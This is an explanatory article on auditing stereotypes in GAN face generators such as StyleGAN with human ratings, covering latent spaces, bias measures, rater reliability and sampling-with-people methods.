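# Auditing social stereotypes in face generators with human ratings

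## What would it mean for a face generator to hold a stereotype?

A face generator is a computer model that produces pictures of people who do not exist. It learns how faces look from a large collection of photographs, which contain patterns in who smiles, who wears glasses and who wears a suit. If women smile more often than men in the photographs, they may also do so in the generated pictures, perhaps by a wider margin. To find out, researchers can run an audit with human ratings, in which they show people a set of faces and ask attribute questions about what is visible (is this person smiling?) and trait questions about what the raters infer (how trustworthy does this person look?). They then compare the answers across groups of faces and across pipeline stages, which are the steps between the training photographs and the images people end up using.

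A stereotype usually means a generalized belief about a group of people. A face generator has no beliefs, but it produces some kinds of faces more often than others, and an auditor can measure what share of ten thousand random faces are women and what share of those women smile. Raters bring their own beliefs to every face they judge, so an auditor who finds that generated women are rated friendlier than generated men has to work out how much of the difference comes from the images and how much from the raters.

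### How StyleGAN makes a face

Most of this work concerns StyleGAN, a family of face generators that Karras, Laine and Aila introduced at NVIDIA in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). In the same paper, they introduced FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and wrote that the dataset inherits all the site's biases.

StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator scores both these images and real photographs on how real they look. Training pushes the generator towards images that score well and the discriminator towards scores that separate real from fake. If the discriminator unfairly gives some kind of face low scores, training therefore pushes the generator to make fewer of them. *Examining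 Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (Grissom, Lei and colleagues, 2024) found this sort of unfairness in StyleGAN3, a later version. Its discriminator gave men with long hair lower scores than men with short hair, and it favoured some colours that are rare in the training photographs. The study tested the discriminator and did not count generated faces, but its result gives a reason not to assume that a generator simply copies its data.

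After training, only the generator is needed, and it makes a face in three steps. First, it takes a list of 512 random numbers, called z. Second, a small eight-layer network, the mapping network M, converts z into another list of 512 numbers, w = M(z). Third, a larger network builds the picture, starting from a block of numbers that is the same for every face and increasing the resolution from 4 by 4 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024. At each layer of this network, w sets the strength of each image feature. Added random noise determines details such as the placement of individual hairs.

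Karras and colleagues explain why w is useful with an invented training set that contains no long-haired men. The random numbers in z follow a fixed distribution, which has no gap where the long-haired men would be. The network therefore has to curve the relation between z and the image so that no z produces a long-haired man. As a result, no straight line through the z numbers changes hair length alone. The w numbers don't have to follow a fixed distribution, so training can undo much of this curving.

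A face generator turns lists of numbers into images, and the space of those lists is its latent space. Each point in the space produces a face, and nearby points produce similar faces. A latent direction is a line through the space along which one visible or perceived property changes. For example, moving one way along an age direction makes the face older, and moving the other way makes it younger. StyleGAN has two latent spaces, z and w, and auditors mostly work in w because its directions change one property with less effect on others.

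Nobody labels these directions in advance, so researchers have to find them. One way is principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the line along which a cloud of points spreads out most, then the line of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) computed w for many random z lists and ran the analysis on the results. In StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, the largest component mostly changed apparent gender. The next one both turned the head and changed apparent gender. This tendency of one latent direction to change several properties at once is called entanglement.

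Some of the entanglements look a lot like stereotypes. When Härkönen and colleagues pushed a face to the "male" extreme of their gender direction, the person tended to appear in front of a microphone, while the "female" extreme was a more frontal portrait. Directions that added lipstick or makeup to women's faces did little or nothing to men's. The researchers could make a face masculine or make it a child's, but they could not produce a "masculine child." These are observations by eye, without raters or counts, but they show that an association can exist in the geometry of the latent space as well as in how often traits appear together in random faces.

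Truncation is the other operation an auditor has to know about. Faces far from the middle of the latent space tend to come out badly, since the training photographs had few examples like them. The remedy is to pull every point towards the average point:

w′ = mean + ψ(w − mean)

Here "mean" is the average w over many random draws, and ψ (psi) is a number the user picks. With ψ = 1, nothing changes. With ψ = 0.7, which Karras and colleagues used for their showcase images (in the coarser layers only), each face keeps 70% of its distance from the average. With ψ = 0, every face becomes the same face, a sort of average of FFHQ. Lowering ψ makes the pictures cleaner and less varied. Because the average face has a particular age, sex and skin colour, truncation can also change the mix of people in the pictures.

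Text-to-image systems generate images from a written prompt rather than from random numbers alone. The prompt leaves most of the face unspecified, so the system has to fill in the rest. In *OASIS Uncovers*, Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) asked several systems for "a photo of an Iranian person" and overwhelmingly got bearded men in turbans and religious dress, none of which the prompt had mentioned. These systems are harder to audit stage by stage. Many use guidance, a setting that makes the image follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety, which may itself shift the associations. LAION-5B, the huge image collection used to train Stable Diffusion, also has no labels for smiles or gender, so there is no ready count of either in the training data. For these reasons, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, left out prompts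 and trained their own generators on labelled photographs.

### What people see in a face and what they infer from it

Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, separate attributes that people read off a face, such as age, from those they read into it, such as trustworthiness. Attribute questions cover the first kind and trait questions cover the second. Over and Cook (2026), in *Understanding the role of cultural learning in the emergence of first impressions*, keep attractiveness apart from traits because finding someone attractive is not a claim about that person's character. In an audit, attractiveness still belongs with the trait questions, because raters judge it on a scale and nobody can check their answers against the picture.

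People can form trait impressions after seeing a face for as little as 34 milliseconds, according to Todorov and colleagues. Todorov, Olivola and colleagues note in *Social attributions from faces* (2015) that psychologists have known since the early twentieth century that people agree about these impressions. For example, people in many cultures see a round face with large eyes and a small chin as naive. But the agreement is far from complete. People tend to trust strangers who resemble themselves, for instance, so raters differ slightly in which faces they trust most. Over and Cook point to growing evidence that earlier research underestimated such personal differences.

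These impressions are poor guides to character. *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (2022), a pair of meta-analyses, puts the correlation between looking trustworthy and being trustworthy at .14 across faces, so looks account for about 2% of the differences in conduct. The figure is .27 when measured by how well individual perceivers do, and the paper concludes that accuracy this modest is unlikely to be of practical use. Two photographs of one person can also get very different ratings, depending on pose, expression and light. People still act on these impressions, and Over and Cook review studies linking them to hiring, criminal sentences and election results.

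A generated face does not belong to a real person, so a rating of its trustworthiness can't be accurate or inaccurate. A trait rating measures how a group of raters responds to an image. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) warns that if raters judge faces with glasses to be more intelligent, it does not follow that people with glasses are more intelligent, or even that intelligent people wear glasses more often.

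Trait ratings also affect one another. The psychologist Edward Thorndike coined the term halo effect for the way one attribute of a person influences judgments of the others. The best-known case is beauty. People assume that an attractive person is happier, better at work and more successfully married, but *An Analysis of the Generalizability and Stability of the Halo Effect* says the evidence supports none of these assumptions. In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) applied a beauty filter to photographs of 462 people and had 2,748 raters judge the originals and the filtered versions. No rater saw the same person in both forms. The filter raised attractiveness ratings by a median of one point on a seven-point scale, and raters also judged the filtered faces to be more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy.

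The halo effect does not appear everywhere. Across roughly 1,000 synthetic faces, Peterson and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.01 between looking smart and looking attractive. Earlier studies had found strong correlations, and the results differed partly because Peterson's faces included children. Smiles also affect ratings. Galinsky, Erol and colleagues (2020), in *Do I trust you when you smile?*, cite studies in which the faces that people judged happy were largely the ones they judged trustworthy. If generated women outscore generated men on attractiveness, trustworthiness and sociability, an auditor should therefore be careful about counting these gaps as three separate findings, since they may reflect a single one.

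### Three findings that share the name of bias

Sometimes "bias" means only that a group is over-represented, regardless of what its members look like. CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, is about 58% female. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) studies generators that were trained on CelebA and make images by removing random noise step by step. It reports that the female majority grew in the networks with more layers.

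In other cases an attribute goes with a group: women smile more often than men in the same set of images. This is an association, and its size is

D = P(attribute | women) − P(attribute | men)

where P(attribute | women) is the share of women's faces that show the attribute. A D of zero means that the attribute is equally common in both groups. A generator could turn out nine men for every woman and still have a D of zero for smiling.

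The remaining finding is that faces with an attribute get higher ratings on a trait. For example, raters might find smiling faces more trustworthy than unsmiling ones. The trait link is the mean rating of the faces with the attribute minus the mean rating of the faces without it. Its calculation doesn't use gender, and it can be large in a set of images where D is zero.

Other measures blend these findings. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) counts the share of images in which group and attribute match the expected pairing, such as male surgeons and female nurses. This works when the experimenter decides how many surgeons and nurses to request. With random faces, the experimenter doesn't set the number of women, so the measure can mislead. If 90% of the faces are women and 70% of each sex smile, smiling women and unsmiling men make up 66% of the images. That looks like a strong pairing, although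 D is zero.

Amplification is growth in the size of D, ignoring its sign, from one pipeline stage to a later one. If D for smiling is 0.2 in the training photographs and 0.3 in the random faces, the generator has amplified the association by 0.1. (Because the sign drops out, an auditor should report D itself as well. An association that flips from women to men is a different matter from one that grows.)

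Amplification is narrower than a change in how common an attribute is. Zhang and colleagues call the latter bias shift and measure it as the difference between an attribute's share in the generated images and its share in real ones. If 50% of the women and 20% of the men smile in the photographs, and 70% and 40% do in the generated faces, smiling has shifted by 20 points. But D, the gap between women and men, is 0.3 in both sets, so there is no amplification.

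Zhang and colleagues found that, on CelebA, the average shift for attributes such as glasses and hats fell to 0.71 percentage points, while for attributes such as smiling and looking young it never went below 3.25. They attribute the difference to the cut-off. Unlike glasses, smiles vary by degree, and many faces lie close to the line between "smiling" and "not smiling", so a slight change in expression moves many of them across it. They used an automatic classifier, but human raters who have to answer yes or no must also draw a line somewhere, and D for smiling will depend on where they draw it.

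Audits of text-to-image systems often compare the images with the world rather than with the training data. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) uses labour statistics as its baseline and tests whether the images lie further from an even split of men and women than the real occupation does. Dehdashtian and colleagues also start from real-world rates, but they count an attribute as stereotyped only if it is more common in the images than in reality and already belongs to the stereotype. By their definition, a system that draws mostly female doctors is biased but does not stereotype, since the familiar stereotype of a doctor is a man. These are sensible measures of how far the images depart from the world, but they cannot show at which stage the departure began. A generator that faithfully reproduced exaggerated training pictures would count as amplifying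 bias when compared with labour statistics, but not when compared with its own training data.

### Where a gap of 0.3 points comes from

An invented example shows how an association and a trait link combine. Suppose that 70% of the women and 40% of the men a generator produces are smiling. Raters judge attractiveness on a seven-point scale, and they give unsmiling faces an average of 4 points and smiling faces 5, for men and women alike.

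The women average 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.7 points, and the men average 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.4. The women's average is 0.3 points higher, although no rater gave anyone extra points for being a woman. The gap is the association (0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3) multiplied by the trait link (5 − 4 = 1).

The gap in attractiveness ratings arises because the generator links gender to smiling and the raters link smiling to attractiveness. If 55% of each sex smiled, the same raters would score women and men alike. The gap would also disappear if the raters stopped caring about smiles, even with every picture unchanged. Harrison and colleagues had people move sliders to make StyleGAN faces fit words like "youthful" or "trustworthy", and cautioned that the resulting faces reflect both the generator's biases and the participants' stereotypes.

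But women would also lead by 0.3 points if the pictures stayed the same and the raters added 0.3 to every woman's face and nothing for a smile. The generator would then contribute nothing to the gap, even though its D for smiling would be as large as before.

To tell the two cases apart, an auditor can compare smiling women with smiling men, and unsmiling women with unsmiling men. Both differences are zero in the original example and 0.3 in the second. The overall trait link is less reliable. With equal numbers of women and men, women make up about 64% of the smiling faces and 33% of the unsmiling ones, so in the second case smiling faces score about 0.09 points higher just because more of them are women's. Computing the trait link separately for women and men removes the error due to gender, but smiling faces might also be younger or better lit. The surest way to rule out such differences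 is to change only the smile on a given face, as far as entanglement allows.

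## What are raters asked, and how many answers are enough?

The smiling example took for granted which faces were smiling and how attractive each one looked. An auditor learns both by asking people, so the result depends on the wording of the question, the answer choices and the number of people who respond.

### Four ways to ask about a face

For attribute questions, raters usually pick from a short list. Harrison and colleagues offered "yes", "no" and "don't know" for things like hats and glasses, and "male", "female" and "other" for gender. An auditor can turn these answers directly into the shares that D compares, but has to decide how to treat "don't know". If 30 answers in 100 about hats are "yes", 50 are "no" and 20 are "don't know", the share is 30% if the auditor counts "don't know" as "no" and 37.5% if the auditor drops those answers. Dark or blurred pictures probably draw more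 "don't know" answers. If one pipeline stage has more such pictures, that alone can make an association seem to change there. Yes-or-no answers also don't record how strongly an attribute is present. If all ten raters say that a person is smiling, the smile could be anything from clear to huge.

Trait questions mostly use numerical scales. *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others* (Hester, Xie and Hehman, 2021) analysed ratings from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"). Raters in Peterson and colleagues' study moved a slider between opposite labels, such as "trustworthy" and "not trustworthy", and had to rely on their own idea of what the words meant. Scales record degree, but *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* (Burton, Burton and colleagues, 2019) lists several faults. People avoid the ends of the scale, which pushes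 the faces' scores closer together. One rater gives the top mark to the best-looking face in the set, while another saves it for an even better-looking face they imagine. Raters can give every face the same number, and they have to remember their earlier marks to stay consistent.

Raters can also agree on the order of the faces but disagree on the numbers, as Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) point out in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*. If one rater gives every face two points more than another does, their ratings correlate perfectly. But if the stricter rater sees only training photographs and the more generous one sees only generated faces, the generator will seem to have made people two points more attractive. The simplest protection is to show every rater a mix of faces from all the stages.

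Raters can choose between two faces instead of scoring each one on a scale, but 50 faces make 1,225 pairs. Burton and colleagues tested best-worst scaling, in which people see five faces at a time and pick the most and the least attractive. This takes about 50 trials for 50 faces. In their experiment, 389 people judged 30 faces using both best-worst choices and a scale, and the average scores from the two methods correlated at 0.99. A person's best-worst choices predicted how they would later rank sets of three faces better than their scale ratings did. An audit that uses only average scores therefore loses little by using a scale.

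One weakness of choices is that they are purely relative. If raters compare training photographs only with each other, and generated faces only with each other, their choices can't show which set looks more trustworthy. It can also be hard to tell what drove a choice. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) measured picture quality by showing people two images and asking which was more likely to be fake. Raters judged images of white people higher in quality than images of Black people, even among real photographs. The researchers could not tell whether the generator, the photographs or the raters caused the difference.

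Raters can also sort faces into a trait, its opposite or neither, such as "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" or "neither". The third option means they don't have to invent an impression. It's better to report the shares of all three answers than just the "trustworthy" share minus the "untrustworthy" share, because that difference can hide how much raters disagree. If 40% of answers are "trustworthy", 10% are "untrustworthy" and 50% are "neither", the difference is 30 percentage points. It is also 30 points if 65% are "trustworthy", 35% are "untrustworthy" and none are "neither", although opinion is then sharply divided.

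### From one rater to thirty

Single-rater agreement, r, is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same faces, averaged over all pairs of raters. Kramer and colleagues had ten students answer each question about a set of photographs. For people the students did not know, r was 0.79 for how masculine or feminine they looked and 0.37 for how dominant they looked. *Dyadic Person Similarity Predicts Similarity in Face Judgements* (Williams and Garrido, 2026) gives 0.3 to 0.4 as the usual range for social judgements of faces, and about 0.7 for agreement between the same rater's first and second ratings. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from lasting differences between raters, not just carelessness.

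Averages are far steadier than single ratings. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a part that all raters share and a part peculiar to one rater. If the shared part makes up a fraction r of the variance, two raters correlate at r. Averaging over k raters leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the rest by k, so the shared fraction of the average is r / (r + (1 − r)/k). Multiplying top and bottom by k gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

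r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Here r_k is the reliability of the average rating from k raters, meaning its expected correlation with the average from k other raters. For r = 0.25, r_k is 0.75/1.5 = 0.50 with three raters and 7.5/8.25 = 0.91 with thirty. The table also includes the two questions from Kramer and colleagues.

| Single-rater agreement | 3 raters | 10 raters | 30 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
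| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 0.37 (dominance) | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.79 (gender) | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Three raters are plenty for the gender question but far too few for most trait questions. Adding more raters also soon makes little difference. At r = 0.25, going from 30 raters to 60 raises reliability only from 0.91 to 0.95.

An auditor can turn the formula round to find the number of raters for a target reliability R:

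k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

With r = 0.25, a reliability of 0.9 takes 27 raters. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of creativity in drawings by language models, estimates r for each question from a pilot on 30 drawings, then sets the number of raters to reach a reliability of 0.75, with a cap of 25. Face researchers often use a rule of thumb instead. The *Toronto Ethnically Diverse face database* aimed for about 40 raters per face, while *Facially Expressive People are More Popular in Newly Formed Groups* considered 20 enough. At r = 0.25, those numbers give reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.87.

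To check reliability after collecting the ratings, researchers can split the raters at random into two halves, average each half's ratings for each face and correlate the averages across faces. Peterson and colleagues, who had at least 30 raters per face, did this with 100 random splits for each question so that their estimate would not depend on a single split. The correlation estimates the reliability of averages from half the raters. To estimate it for the full set, the auditor applies the formula again with k = 2, so a correlation of 0.80 becomes 1.6/1.8 = 0.89.

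Kramer and colleagues criticize Cronbach's alpha, the reliability statistic that most face studies report, because it rises with the number of raters even if the agreement between them stays the same. A high alpha therefore doesn't mean that people agree. When the researchers asked students how much each stranger looked like the student's own mother or father, which the students had no reason to agree on, the ratings from pairs of students correlated at just 0.08. With a correlation of only 0.10, 80 raters would still produce an alpha of 0.90. The average rating would be repeatable, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that "people see" a given face that way.

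The value of r depends on the faces as well as the question. Kramer and colleagues found more shared taste in attractiveness than an earlier study did. They suspect this is because their faces covered a wider range of ages, and students tend to agree that older faces are less attractive. By the same reasoning, r should fall when truncation makes the faces more alike. An auditor who measures reliability on varied training photographs can't assume that it will hold for a narrower set of generated faces.

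### What noisy answers do to a result

Unreliable ratings make correlations look weaker than they are. Burton and colleagues cite the psychologist Charles Spearman for this limit, which takes a simple form when the errors in the two measures are independent:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between how formally people are dressed and how intelligent they look is 0.5. If the clothing ratings have a reliability of 0.9 and the intelligence ratings only 0.5, the auditor will see a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.34. If clothing has an observed correlation of 0.45 with another trait whose ratings are more reliable, the auditor might wrongly conclude that clothing matters less for perceived intelligence than for that trait. Dividing the observed correlation by √(0.9 × 0.5) corrects the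 shrinkage on average, but if the reliabilities are rough estimates, the corrected correlation will be rough too.

Wrong answers to attribute questions also shrink D. If raters mislabel 10% of smiling faces as unsmiling and 10% of unsmiling faces as smiling, a true D of 0.30 comes out as 0.30 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.24. This can produce amplification out of nothing. If the generated faces are cleaner than the photographs and raters mislabel only 5% of them, the same true D comes out as 0.27, and the generator appears to have increased the association by 0.03. (If raters are quicker to see a smile on a woman than on a man, D can also come out too large.)

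### More faces or more raters?

A confidence interval shows how much a result might change if someone repeated the study with a new sample. In an audit, that could mean new faces or new raters. Harrison and colleagues computed intervals for their attribute questions by bootstrapping over images. They drew random samples from their own set of images many times, allowing repeats within each sample, and recalculated the result each time. When they tested how well faces fitted words such as "trustworthy", they computed the intervals over participants.

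An interval over images shows whether another batch of faces from the same generator would likely give a similar D. If 70% of 150 women and 40% of 150 men are smiling, the 95% interval for D runs from about 0.19 to 0.41, even with perfect labels. With 300 faces at each of two pipeline stages, the difference between their D values is uncertain by about 0.15 either way, so an increase from 0.3 to 0.4 could easily be chance. Adding raters won't reduce this uncertainty, so the auditor needs more faces.

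An interval over raters shows whether other people would have answered the same way. Suppose half of all raters add a point to every woman's attractiveness score and half don't. A panel of six could contain five who add the point, and showing those six ten thousand faces would only measure their habits more precisely. To claim that a result holds for new faces and new raters, an auditor has to resample both.

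Accounting for each rater's habits can greatly change how many raters a study needs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared ways of simulating repeated rating studies. On DICES, a set of safety judgements about chatbot conversations, the best number of raters by one measure was 40 when the simulation ignored each rater's habits across items and 100 when it included them. People who rate faces also have such habits, though the numbers will differ.

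### How much of the taste is shared

Kramer and colleagues had each student rate every photograph twice, which let them separate lasting personal taste from passing noise. For unfamiliar faces, shared taste accounted for 79% of the lasting variation in ratings on the gender question, 69% on attractiveness, 59% on trustworthiness and 45% on dominance. Each question had ten raters, mostly women of about 19, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the order is plausible.

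Hester and colleagues had far more data: 2.6 million ratings of 120 faces on 13 traits, from 11,481 people in 45 countries. On average, differences between the faces explained only 10% of the variation in ratings. Differences between raters, some of whom rated every face highly, explained 29%, and individual raters' reactions to particular faces explained another 16%. But all the faces had neutral expressions and came from a standard research database. Differences between faces would probably explain more of the variation in an audit of random StyleGAN faces, which include smiles and a wide range of ages.

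The 29% matters for how an auditor assigns faces to raters. If every rater judges every face, a generous rater raises all the scores equally and the gaps between faces stay the same. If each face gets its own raters, some faces will get more generous raters than others. On Hester's averages, a reliability of 0.9 within one country would take about 50 raters per face if the raters are shared and nearly 80 if they are not. Subtracting each rater's average recovers much of the loss, but only if all the raters saw a similar mix of faces. If a rater saw only faces that other people had tuned to look attractive, the subtraction would remove the effect the auditor wants to measure.

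Country and region explained just 3.2% of the variation in individual ratings, but they matter more in group averages, because averaging over many people removes personal taste and leaves national taste in place. Differences in how countries and regions see particular faces accounted for about 1.1% of the variation, against 10% for the faces themselves. The averages of two very large groups from different regions would therefore correlate at roughly 10/11.1, or 0.90, which makes ratings from one region a decent but imperfect guide to the rankings in another.

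*To which world regions does the valence-dominance model of social perception apply?* (2021) tested whether ratings of different traits are related to one another in the same way everywhere. In this model, two dimensions underlie all social judgements of faces. Valence is roughly how good or bad a person's intentions seem, and dominance is how powerful the person looks. The study collected ratings from 11,570 people in 41 countries and 11 world regions. The model held across regions under its original statistical method, which forces the two dimensions to be uncorrelated, but it generalized much less well under a method that lets them correlate.

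This is compatible with what Hester and colleagues found. People in two regions may largely agree on which faces look trustworthy and which look dominant, but differ in how strongly they associate the two traits. Region therefore matters less when an audit asks about one trait than when it combines several into a single score. Geographic distance is also a poor predictor of agreement. *Self-reported social media use does not affect cross-cultural consensus in first impressions* found that Turkish raters agreed with Czech raters about as much as Vietnamese raters did, although Turkey is much closer to the Czech Republic.

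### The face that came just before

Ratings also depend on what the rater has just seen. In *Time, space and feature similarity determine attractive and repulsive serial biases*, Marini, Sutherland and colleagues (2026) showed people two computer-generated faces in turn and asked how trustworthy each looked on a seven-point scale. If the first face had been on screen for one second, it pulled the next rating towards its own level, by 0.04 points at the peak of the fitted curve. After nine seconds on screen, it pushed the next rating away by 0.08 points. Whether the two faces showed the same person mattered more. In the one-second experiment, the first face pulled the next rating closer by 0.22 points when both were versions of the same person, but pushed it away by 0.08 points when they were different people.

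These effects are small and come from groups of 25 people, but the gap in the smiling example was also only 0.3 points. Random faces show different people, so each face should push the next face's rating slightly away from its own. These shifts mostly cancel out if every rater gets a new random order, but not if the auditor first shows all the women or all the faces from one pipeline stage. Experiments that show many versions of one face run a greater risk, since a rater who has just seen the trustworthy version may rate the untrustworthy one too high.

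The other faces in the set can also affect ratings. Peterson and colleagues warn that "attractive" may mean something different when the set includes children's faces. Removing those faces afterwards does not solve the problem, because they may already have influenced the ratings of adult faces.

### Can anyone read gender or ethnicity from a picture?

D compares women with men, so someone has to classify each face by gender. People don't always look like the gender they are, ethnic categories vary from place to place, and one person can belong to several, so a picture can't determine which category is right. Harrison and colleagues call fixed categories "a substantial simplification" but defend them as necessary for a task that participants could understand.

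Maluleke and colleagues say they measure perceived race and make no claim about anybody's actual race. Their raters chose between "Black", "white", "Non-Black or Non-white" and "Cannot Determine". To check the ratings, the researchers used 1,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection with existing race labels, and merged its seven categories into three to reduce ambiguity. The raters' answers matched the labels 76% of the time, with the least confusion between faces perceived as Black and faces perceived as white.

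This reply is strong for generated faces because they have no true identity to get wrong, and because viewers can apply stereotypes only to what they see. Training photographs do show real people, but an auditor comparing them with generated faces needs the same kind of label for both. The labels still depend on who is looking, so an audit with American raters measures gender and race as Americans perceive them.

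Raters may also use the attribute to decide the category, and calling the category "perceived" does not solve this problem. Suppose there are 40 faces that everyone sees as women, 40 that everyone sees as men and 20 that could be either, and a quarter of each group wears a suit. If raters classify the doubtful faces in suits as men and the other doubtful faces as women, suits appear on 10 of 55 "women" (18%) and 15 of 45 "men" (33%). D is then −0.15, entirely because of how raters classified the doubtful faces. A "can't tell" option helps if people use it. The auditor can also compute D with and without the doubtful faces. In this example, D is zero without them.

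### Why the same people should not answer everything

A similar circularity arises if the same person answers both attribute and trait questions. Suppose half the raters like a face with a faint half-smile, call it smiling and rate its trustworthiness 5. The other half don't like it, call it unsmiling and rate it 4. Matching each rater's two answers would then link smiling to one extra point of trustworthiness, even though everyone saw the same face. This link disappears if different people answer the two questions, because one person's mood or liking for the face can no longer affect both answers.

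Harrison and colleagues asked their attribute questions in a separate experiment from the trait ratings. For the same reason, it helps to give each rater only one trait question. Kramer and colleagues did this with their students, and Peterson's and Hester's raters also judged one trait each. This requires more raters, but it keeps the halo effect from passing directly from one of a rater's answers to the next.

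Groups of raters who each judge a different trait can still share a stereotype. *Facial Impressions Are Predicted by the Structure of Group Stereotypes* (Xie, Flake and colleagues, 2021) found that among 4,247 American adults, people's own racial and gender stereotypes predicted which traits went together in their impressions of faces. *Conceptual trait associations predict impressions of highly variable faces* found that British raters' general ideas about which traits go together shared 39% of their variance with how trait ratings went together across everyday photographs. If most people believe that kind people are honest, a group rating kindness and another rating honesty will tend to favour the same faces, even though no rater has judged both traits.

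## How can people steer a generator towards a face that looks trustworthy?

Raters usually judge faces that a researcher has already picked. If they judge 300 random faces, an auditor learns which of the 300 look most trustworthy, but the face people picture when they hear "trustworthy" may not be among them. Nobody can rate every possible face either, because even ten sliders with five positions each give nearly ten million combinations (5^10). One solution is to let people's answers determine which face comes next.

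### Choosing between two pictures

In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, Sanborn and Griffiths (2007) showed people two pictures at a time and asked which one came from a given category, such as giraffes. The computer kept the chosen picture, changed it at random to make a new one, and showed people both. The kept pictures form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each item depends only on the one before it. In a test with stick figures that could vary in nine ways, one person's chains moved towards figures that resembled giraffes, horses, cats or dogs, depending on the category.

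The procedure relies on a model of how people choose. Let p(x) be how strongly a person associates picture x with the category. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = p(x) / (p(x) + p(y))

If picture A is three times as strongly associated with the category as picture B, the person picks A 75% of the time. Suppose A and B are the only pictures. In the long run, the chain is at A 75% of the time and at B 25%. It moves from A to B in 0.75 × 0.25 of all steps and from B to A in 0.25 × 0.75, so the shares stay the same. The moves between any pair of pictures cancel in this way, so each picture eventually turns up in proportion to its association with the category. The chain therefore shows what the person thinks a typical giraffe looks like and how much variety their idea of a giraffe allows.

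Sanborn and Griffiths checked the method on a category they had taught people. Participants learned that fish from a fish farm had similar heights, while ocean fish could be any height. They then picked which fish in each pair came from the farm. Across 40 people, the chains recovered the average height well but tended to overestimate the spread. The researchers had excluded eight other people whose chains started at different heights and never crossed, so the results make the method look slightly better than it would in everyday use.

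Peterson, Suchow and colleagues (2018), in *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces*, ran the procedure in the latent space of a face generator, using the categories male, female, happy and sad. Fifty people made about 3,200 choices. For comparison, other people chose between pairs of faces drawn at random, regardless of earlier answers. A further 30 people consistently preferred the average faces from the chains to those from the random pairs, even when the random-pair averages were based on twice as many choices. The chains' average "happy" face had a full smile, while the one from random pairs barely showed teeth.

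The procedure is slow, though, because a choice between two pictures gives at most one bit of information. Someone also has to decide how much each new picture should differ from the last. With small changes, it takes many choices to reach a face that looks trustworthy, while large changes mostly produce pictures that nobody would choose.

### One slider at a time

Gibbs Sampling with People (GSP), which Harrison and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the two pictures with a slider. For faces, the sliders controlled the ten largest principal components of StyleGAN's w numbers. Each could move up to two standard deviations from its mean, while the other 502 components stayed fixed.

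A chain starts from random settings of all ten components. A participant sees a face, a word such as "trustworthy" and a slider for the first component. Moving the slider plays a short video in which only that component changes, and the participant stops where the face fits the word best. Four other people do the same from the same starting face. The average of their five settings becomes the new value of the first component, and five people who have not yet worked on that chain then adjust the second. After the tenth component, the chain returns to the first. The computer randomly reverses the slider's direction so that people who tend to drag to the right don't all push the face the same way.

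The theory assumes that a person judges how well the face at each slider position fits the word, with some random error, and picks the position that seems best. The fit without the error is the position's utility, u. If the errors at different positions are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed relative of the bell curve), the probability of choosing position i is

p(i) = exp(γ u_i) / Σ_j exp(γ u_j)

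The denominator adds up the same expression for every position, so p(i) is proportional to exp(γ × utility). γ (gamma) is larger when the errors are smaller. If three positions have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, people choose them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time when γ = 1. When γ = 3, they choose the best one 95% of the time.

A made-up example with two sliders shows why repeating these choices many times samples from the faces people associate with the word. One slider adds a smile and the other adds glasses. For this word, exp(γ × utility) is 1 for a plain face with neither, 4 for a smile alone, 2 for glasses alone and 3 for both. Many chains start from the plain face, and people set the two sliders in turn.

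| Share of chains at each face | Neither | Smile | Glasses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After the smile slider | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| After the glasses slider | 7% | 46% | 13% | 34% |
| After the smile slider again | 10% | 42% | 19% | 29% |
| Long run | 10% | 40% | 20% | 30% |

After three settings, the shares are close to 1 : 4 : 2 : 3. Once they reach these proportions, they stay there. For instance, half the faces have no glasses, and people give four-fifths of those a smile, so smiling faces without glasses remain 40% of the total. Nobody has to compare all four faces, or know what the other slider does. The same argument works for ten sliders with many positions, although the chains may need more steps.

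If people's settings follow a bell curve, averaging five of them has the same effect as multiplying γ by five. The chain then stays closer to the faces that fit best and shows less variety than people's associations allow. Averaging can also produce a face that nobody chose when people want opposite things. For example, if three people push a slider to −2 and two push it to +2, the average is −0.4.

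Harrison and colleagues compared GSP with the two-picture procedure on colours, which have three dimensions. Participants searched for colours that matched words such as "lavender" and "eggshell", and new raters scored the results. GSP reached better colours in fewer steps, and it still did better after the researchers accounted for the extra time that sliders take. They did not repeat the comparison with faces, so an advantage for faces is plausible but untested.

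### Eighteen chains of faces

The main face experiment used six words: "attractive", "fun", "intelligent", "serious", "trustworthy" and "youthful". Each word had three chains of 50 steps, and the 18 chains together collected 4,500 slider settings. The 293 participants, all US residents recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, made about 15 settings each.

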